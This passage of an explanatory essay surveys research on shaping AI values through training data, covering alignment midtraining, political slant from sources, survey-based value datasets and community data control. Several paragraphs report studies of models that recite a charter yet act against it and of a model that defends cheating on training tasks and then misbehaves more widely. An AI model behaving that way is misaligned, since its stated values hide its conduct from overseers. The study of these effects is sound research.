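A government is likely to care about more specific values than an AI's obedience to its developers. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested one such value, concern for animals. Developers mostly ignore it, so any change is easier to attribute to the added data. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,500 invented reports and policy papers. These presented animal welfare as something that competent institutions consider, and asserted that helpful and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for other species, but never told the reader to care about animals. The researchers trained a second copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

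The test had 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife and town planning, and a language model graded the answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh repeated the test after training both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

| Unrelated examples since | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

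The advantage fell from 36 points to 6 and then to almost nothing. These figures support the paper's abstract, which acknowledges that the advantage disappeared, even though the paper lists survival through later fine-tuning among its contributions. Five thousand examples is also very few compared with the more than two million conversations that Tice and colleagues used. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of training explains the discrepancy, because they added their documents to a model that had already been through post-training.

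The comparison between documents and answers isn't fair either, because the first copy was trained on 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the second on 0.19 million, a ratio of 27 to 1. The grader is another weakness, because the same version of Google's Gemini also wrote the documents. When other companies' models wrote the documents from the same templates, scores fell from about 47% to 37% or 38%. Brazilek and Tidmarsh attribute this to writing quality, but a grader biased toward text like its own would produce the same pattern, and nobody has yet compared its grades with those of human experts.

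Two of the study's other results are relevant to national corpora. Documents that linked compassion to AI assistants had more effect than documents about animal welfare alone. Models trained on the animal documents also showed more compassion towards people than models trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned people. That difference remained after unrelated tuning, though the test of compassion towards people had only 15 questions.

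### The last text before post-training

Added text can also have effects that appear only after later training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a one-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining and trained each on a final 500 million tokens of a single kind of text. Two copies got web pages, one got mathematics, one got synthetic lessons, and one got prose about how AI ought to behave. The sixth got safety text, in which harmful requests come with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers.

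Identical instruction tuning then taught all six copies to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards they differed by only about one point on refusals, instruction-following and general ability, so a developer would have treated them as interchangeable. The next stage, ordinary preference tuning, had the side effect of lowering the refusal rate, by 32 points in a copy that had finished on web pages and by 24 points in the one that had finished on safety text. Prose about how AI should behave did little or nothing to prevent this drop.

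The protection appeared only when the safety text came last, and it almost disappeared when the 500 million tokens amounted to only a few hundredths of a per cent of the text before them. Taiwan's corpus, if placed at the end of Olmo 3's pretraining, would amount to about 0.1% of the text before it, near the bottom of the range in which Lu and colleagues found an effect. If a developer placed it earlier, it might have no effect.

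A small amount of later data can also override the documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world of trading ships in which an AI assigns crews to voyages. It can choose the cheapest crews, or follow a charter that shares the work out fairly. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about the charter, and then on 8,192 worked examples in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required. When they tested the model on cases where the two rules conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheapest crew against the charter, the model followed the charter 13% of the time.

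When asked, the second model still recited the charter and endorsed it about as readily as the first. Another model, which reasoned before answering, sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew. A ministry that checked its corpus by asking a model about national values could therefore get the right answers even if the model does not act on those values.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* also tests whether documents can teach a rule that later examples never demonstrate. Two of the charter's seven rules appeared only in the documents. Training on the documents raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in the large model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' worked cases of the two rules with general descriptions. Official writing contains many statements of principle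 but fewer examples of someone making a sacrifice to follow one, so a state corpus may contain little of the material that works best.

Other recent work also finds a gap between professed belief and behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used documents to teach a model that cheating on its training tasks was compatible with good character. The model defended this belief even in debate, but still misbehaved more widely once it had learned to cheat. Stating the same idea in the prompts during training prevented the wider misbehaviour. Results also do not carry over reliably from one model to another. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) found a benefit from added documents in a 120-billion-parameter model, but the benefit did not hold up robustly in smaller and larger models of the same family.

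### Adding text and removing it

The first study suggests that adding text to a corpus reduces misaligned choices more than removing text does. Filtering out 9% of the documents lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. Adding 1% instead lowered it to 9%. After post-training, doing both gave a rate of 16%, no better than the 13% from adding alone. Tice and colleagues argue that a model needs examples of an AI considering a bad action and rejecting it, which a filter can't supply.

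The comparison is biased towards adding, however, because the team wrote thousands of documents for each matched question, while the filter was a crude list of keywords. A careful filter might do better. But adding should have an advantage for governments too, because deleting criticism of a policy leaves a model to answer from whatever else it has learned, while publishing thousands of articles on the likely questions gives it answers to repeat. Waight and colleagues found such repetition when they trained a model on scripted Chinese news. Deletion works best on particular facts, which a model can't reconstruct if no other text mentions them.

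How much added text helps depends heavily on how closely the test resembles it. In OpenAI's experiment, the effect was clear on the questions that had inspired the documents, smaller on the textbook questions, and inconsistent in chat and agent tests. If a government commissioned documents for the questions it expected and then tested the model on those questions, it would probably report a success. That result would be little evidence of how the model handles a citizen's complaint or drafts a planning decision.

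### From documents about AI to political values

Documents about AI have an advantage over political documents because they describe the role the model is given in the test. The test begins by telling the model that it is an AI, and the model has already learned from the documents what AIs do. An article in favour of lower taxes describes what some people think, which a model can learn without adopting the view. The animal study fits this explanation, since its documents worked better when they were about AI assistants.

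Added political documents also have to compete with more existing documents on the same subject. A corpus contains few accounts of an AI deciding whether to make its successor loyal to itself, so a few thousand new ones can outnumber them. But Ceron and colleagues classed 3.84% of the documents in Olmo 3's pretraining data as left-leaning and 2.17% as right-leaning. If a government added right-leaning documents equal to 1% of the corpus, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would fall from 1.77 to about 1.21.

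Post-training also treats the two kinds of value differently. Developers train assistants to reject deception, but on party politics they usually aim for balance, so an added slant may remain in the model without showing in its answers. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) altered a model's internal activity in a direction associated with progressive advocacy. The version without post-training began to write partisan text, while the post-trained version stayed balanced. The paper concludes that the partisan structure remains inside the post-trained model. Part of its evidence is weak, because the way it calculates its internal score guarantees an equal shift in both versions.

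Once a model learns a political slant, the slant may spread to more topics than a lesson about AI would. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on left- or right-leaning answers about economics that were factually defensible and passed moderation. The model's views shifted the same way on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste, probably because people who write about politics tend to hold these views together. The training data consisted of questions and answers, so the result is evidence about post-training, where a small dataset has the most influence.

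*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) is the closest political counterpart to the document experiments. The researchers took two Qwen models and trained one copy of each on the Wikipedia versions of 52,304 articles, and another copy on the versions in Grokipedia, the encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok. They then measured how often each copy accepted arguments from left-leaning and right-leaning users in simulated debates. After training on Wikipedia, the 8-billion-parameter model accepted left-leaning users' arguments more often than right-leaning users', by 13.1 percentage points. After training on Grokipedia, it favoured right-leaning users by 1.2 points. The 32-billion-parameter model favoured left-leaning users by 8.6 points after training on Wikipedia and by 0.1 points after training on Grokipedia.

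This experiment resembles a state's choice of sources more closely than the AI documents do, because both copies learned about the same subjects from ordinary reference articles that nobody had written to match the test. It is good evidence that the choice of source can shift a political tendency. But Elbouanani and colleagues tested the models straight after this training, so the experiment can't show whether a developer's usual post-training would bring the old gap back.

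## Collecting people's values directly

Any values a model picks up from encyclopedias, newspapers and ministry reports are a by-product, because people write those texts for other purposes. Developers can also collect values on purpose, by asking people what they think or which answers they prefer and training a model on the replies. What the model learns then depends on who is asked, who asks and which replies are possible.

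### From survey answers to training examples

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Interviewers for the two surveys questioned 156,658 people in 92 countries between 2017 and 2022. The national samples are representative and usually include at least 1,200 people.

The researchers, at Cornell University, sorted the survey's 59 groups of questions and kept the 41 about values, meaning those that asked how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing, such as whether children should learn obedience. They dropped questions about perceptions of fact, such as whether elections are fair, and about faith and personal practice, such as how often someone attends religious services. They then drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex,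 age and education.

For each person and each group of questions, a language model used the person's demographic details and answers to write five everyday dilemmas, each with a reply the person would presumably prefer and one they would presumably reject. A second prompt expanded both replies to the length of a chatbot's answer. The instructions were for the model to take sides and not sound neutral. This should give 2,000 × 41 × 5 = 410,000 examples, though the paper reports about 500,000.

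One example is based on the survey answers of a Brazilian woman in her fifties. In it, her co-workers are planning an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month at their factory. The preferred reply advises her to stay out of the strike and report the danger through official channels, while the rejected reply says that workers are strong when they stand together. Her attitude to strikes came from the survey, but the language model invented the accidents and the arguments.

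Agarwal and colleagues read 50 generated examples and judged that 49 matched the person's survey answers, though some details were odd, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. They also tested whether a classifier could tell which of five countries a person came from. It was right 89% of the time with the original answers and 78% with the generated examples, compared with 20% for guessing, so the generated examples kept most of the national differences.

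### What the training changed

The team trained a separate copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the copies on 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, an older study that scored 62 societies on nine cultural dimensions, such as assertiveness and respect for hierarchy. GLOBE's scores come from about 17,300 middle managers, who aren't representative of their countries' populations. Another language model rated each answer from 1 to 7, and the error was the average gap between a copy's mean scores and its country's GLOBE scores.

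Training reduced the error by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. The larger figure is relative to the same model before training, although the paper's abstract describes it as an improvement on "strong baselines". In a more demanding comparison, training on examples written from invented Indian personas reduced the error by 7.0%, while training on the same number of survey-based examples reduced it by 18.1%. Real answers therefore contributed something about India that was missing from the examples a language model produced without them.

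The trained models were still far from their targets. For India, the error fell from 1.30 points to 0.94. The real profiles of the five countries differ from each other by only 0.49 points on average, so another country's profile would typically match India's better than the model trained on Indian answers does.

The five trained models were also very similar, on average 0.09 points apart, which is 18% of the real spread between countries. A model trained for one of the other countries would therefore typically differ from India's profile by no more than about 1.03 points. This suggests that most of the improvement had little to do with India. Training the models to imitate the preferred replies, without showing them the rejected ones, preserved up to 30% of the spread.

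The researchers also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. They chose the trained model over the untrained one 66% of the time overall (72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result could be due to chance). They chose it over a model trained on an earlier dataset from Meta 57% of the time overall, which could also be due to chance. All the comparisons used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most.

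Evaluators had to say which answer was more typical of their country's values, whether or not they shared them, so it matters less that 52 of the 68 Indian evaluators were under 30 and 53 were men. However, this instruction may also favour answers that fit a recognisable stereotype. One Japanese evaluator explained that Japanese society emphasises harmony, but personally valued individual expression more. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) warns that data generated from people's profiles can reproduce stereotypes already present in the model that generates it, and appears to count PLURAL among such datasets.

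### How a 60% majority gets every answer

Suppose 60% of a country thinks that adult children should take in an ageing parent, and 40% thinks that a good care home is just as loving. A developer asks a representative sample which of two replies they prefer and trains a model on their choices. The model will hardly ever express the minority view, even though the sample is fair.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out why. If a share p of people prefer A and the model starts out neutral, then after ideal training

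odds of A over B = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Here β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Developers usually set it between 0.01 and 0.1, and Agarwal and colleagues used 0.1. With β at 0.1, the odds in the example are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. If the developer always takes the model's most likely answer, as Agarwal and colleagues did in their tests, every user gets view A.

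The problem is that β also controls how varied the answers are. Slocum and colleagues use a separate setting, α, for variety and call the result soft preference learning. With a neutral starting model, α replaces β in the formula.

| Training | Answers giving view A | Answers giving view B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, β = 0.01 | practically all | practically none |
| Standard, β = 0.1 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
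| Soft, α = 0.5 | 69.2% | 30.8% |
| Soft, α = 1 | 60% | 40% |

In the experiments, a setting between the standard one and full proportionality worked best, because quality fell when answers became too varied. Some disagreement is also noise. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the training dataset, and researchers think much of this was random.

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use people's comparisons of answers to estimate how large each group of like-minded people could be, then give each group's favourite answer a share of the output close to the group's size. The method doesn't require labels for who belongs to which group. With more than two possible answers, the shares can't be exact, because different populations can produce identical comparisons. Developers can also train a separate reward model for each group and mix the results, or adapt a model to each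 user, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes.

PLURAL's data is less stark than the example because its dilemmas include personal details, so a model could learn that an old farmer and a young engineer want different advice. But users' questions often lack such details, and PLURAL's main test wouldn't show whether a model had left out a minority's view. Suppose view A scores 6 on one of the test's scales, view B scores 2, and the national average is 4.4. A model that expressed each view in the right proportion would get a perfect score, but so would one that always gave a lukewarm answer worth 4.4, even though nobody in the country holds that view.

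One drawback of proportional answers is that someone who asks what to do about their mother would get advice chosen at random, and might get the opposite advice the next day. Proportions make sense when a model writes a thousand short stories or simulates an electorate, but when one person has a decision to make, it seems better to set out both views or ask which considerations matter to them.

### Values from an official list

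Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *C-VARC*, built the Chinese Value Rule Corpus from the twelve core socialist values, which China's dataset standards also cite, rather than from a sample of people. They consulted experts to divide these into 50 narrower values, then gathered 257,609 short rules of conduct to fit them. Just over half of the rules in the first version came from web pages and about 3% from the *People's Daily*. Another 27% came from two English-language collections of social norms, after a language model had discarded the rules that did not fit the framework.

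Forty reviewers with backgrounds in AI or philosophy checked 36,000 of the rules and rewrote the 204 that conflicted with the framework. For example, they replaced a rule in favor of proposing ideas about paying surrogate mothers with a statement that surrogacy is illegal and seriously unethical. A survey would have recorded approval of surrogacy as one person's opinion, but the reviewers treated it as an error to correct. Conflicts were rare partly because the rules had already been filtered.

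Wu and colleagues then asked five Chinese annotators to choose between the corpus's rules and contrasting ones in 170 scenarios. The annotators picked the corpus's rule 87.5% to 98.2% of the time. This is weak evidence of a shared culture, since some of the alternatives said that selling drugs is fine or encouraged suicide. The political scenarios are more informative. They contrasted rules such as "Supporting communism is good" with ones such as "We should not be communists", and the annotators' agreement with the corpus ranged from 68% to 96%. Three Chinese models agreed with the corpus at least 80% of the time, compared with 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 25% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The paper's main claim about cultural consistency excludes politics.

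The corpus can also produce training data. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 examples raised its score on a Chinese test of moral judgement from 81.5% to 86.1%. The rules shaped only the questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro generated the answers without being given the rule or value behind each question, so any opinions the Qwen model picked up came from DeepSeek.

The corpus's makers work mainly at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, and at research institutes for AI safety in Beijing. The paper names no funder, so it is unclear whether any official body commissioned the corpus. Wu and colleagues say the corpus isn't meant to represent everyone's values in China. PLURAL also covers China, with 100 survey respondents. A developer who wanted a model with "Chinese values" could get quite different results depending on which of the two they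 used.

### Who answers, and what they can choose

Before PLURAL, the main attempt to link feedback to individuals was PRISM. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries to chat with 21 language models and rate the answers (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Participants described their values and chose the topics, and each rating stayed linked to a profile of the person who gave it. The funders included Meta, Microsoft and public research councils.

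The profiles show that PRISM's international sample was narrow. All the participants spoke English and used the same website for paid online tasks, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. The site offered representative samples only for Britain and the United States. Agarwal and colleagues counted nine participants from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting different groups of Americans choose one model for everybody. When only men chose, other people tended to get a model they liked less. When only white people chose, the average rating across the population was, surprisingly, higher than when a representative group did, but non-white participants were worse off. No model was the favourite more than 45% of the time. People also disagreed about whether a model should reflect their values. They rated the importance of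 this at 54 out of 100 on average, with a wide spread, whereas factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness all scored above 85.

Even in a perfect sample, people can choose only from the answers they are offered. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the source of the Meta dataset that PLURAL competed with. Participants chose among answers that the researchers had selected to express different values, such as religious or secular ones. Opinions varied widely within every country. But when 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers were secular and favoured self-expression, and the models matched only 41% of people's preferences.

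The options in preference datasets usually come from sampling one model several times. In Zhang and colleagues' test, only 15% of sets of four such answers included one with traditional values. A religious participant would usually have had to pick the least unsuitable secular answer, and the dataset would have recorded that choice as a preference. Recruiting more religious people can't fix this, because the problem is in the answers they are offered. When the researchers simply asked one model for four responses that represent diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. They found that models trained with standard methods could not learn traditional preferences from PRISM's original answers, but learned them much better from sets made this way.

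### Language data under community control

All these projects leave the important choices to researchers. Some communities want to make those choices themselves. The best-known example is a speech project by Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five local tribes. In 2018 it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of Māori phrases in ten days. It used the recordings to build a speech recogniser, partly to transcribe its archive of older native speakers.

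Te Hiku controls the data in three ways. It sets the priorities, which is why it put transcribing elders ahead of projects such as a voice assistant for shopping. Its licence, based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, lets outsiders use the data only if they respect Māori values and pass benefits back to Māori people. It can also refuse access, as it did when an American company offered to pay for Māori speech data. India's BHASHINI also depends on volunteers, but they have no comparable veto over who uses the recordings.

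The veto covers only the data the community holds. When OpenAI released its Whisper speech recogniser in 2022, it listed 1,381 hours of Māori in the training data, which it had collected from the internet. That is more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded. Te Hiku objected publicly that nobody had asked.

Control also takes money and time. Someone has to review requests, keep the recordings secure and pay lawyers if a user breaks the terms. Refusing a large company may leave speakers with worse products, and young people may then use English with their devices. Te Hiku could afford its approach partly because in 2019 the government granted it about NZ$13 million over seven years. The community made the choices, but it depends on the state for the next grant. A community organisation can also fail to represent everyone, since five northern tribes do not speak for all Māori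 and dialects differ by region.

The Minimum Viable Dataset framework, released in 2026, is meant to make this approach easier to copy. In *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI*, the Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI) describes it as a way for a community to assess how well AI serves its language, decide which tools it wants and work out what data those tools need. CODI treats community governance as a requirement alongside technical readiness and cultural representation, arguing that AI can translate a language without representing its speakers. Companies don't have to follow the framework, and CODI still has to turn it into a usable toolkit.

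### What a values survey can miss

A values survey depends on its designers' categories as much as a census does. PLURAL's makers added their own categories when they decided which questions were about values, and the two researchers who sorted the questions agreed on only 80% of the groups. PLURAL also leaves out belief in God, which many people would give as the reason for their moral rules.

Categories also affected which countries PLURAL covers. After picking the five test countries, the researchers drew the other 15 to balance the groups on a well-known cultural map. The map puts Zimbabwe, a mostly Christian country, in an "African-Islamic" group with Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. As a result, the first release includes Iceland but no Arab country, and only one country in Africa. The method would work for all 92 countries in the survey, so this gap is easy to fill.

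A sample of 100 people per country is harder to defend. It matches the population on sex, age and education, but not on religion, ethnicity or region. If a minority makes up 1% of a country, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of its members.

Governments can influence a survey before any developer sees it. Since 2004, China has required official approval for social surveys with foreign involvement, so the state can affect which questions researchers ask and where they ask them. People may also hide their opinions. When Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick asked people in China directly about the Communist Party, more than 90% expressed support. In list experiments, where people say only how many statements on a list they agree with, the researchers estimated support at between 50% and 70%. A model trained on the direct answers would learn what people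 consider safe to tell an interviewer.

### When local opinion conflicts with rights

Even if the sample is good and people answer honestly, the majority may hold views that deny rights to others. When respondents said that men should have more right to a job than women, or that bribery can be justified, PLURAL contains examples that argue for those views. Agarwal and colleagues chose not to correct such answers because they did not want to impose their own values on the data.

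Training on PLURAL hardly changed the models' average error on gender equality. The researchers suggest that the Llama model's existing safety training limited the change, and they ask whether a closer match would have been faithful representation or harmful bias.

How much weight survey data deserves depends partly on what the model is doing. The data is good evidence for telling a user what most people in Malaysia think about working mothers. It is a much weaker reason to advise a Malaysian manager to hire a man over a mother, since rights exist partly to protect people from majorities. Many of the test dilemmas don't involve a conflict between majority opinion and rights. One is about whether to apply for a promotion that would mean competing with colleagues, and a model could reasonably favor different choices in Japan and Brazil.

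Somebody still has to decide which questions are matters of local custom and which are matters of rights. A government could classify women's employment as custom, and a foreign company could treat its own country's habits as universal rights. Agarwal and colleagues leave these decisions to "the alignment community", which consists largely of researchers at companies and universities, who were not chosen through a survey either.
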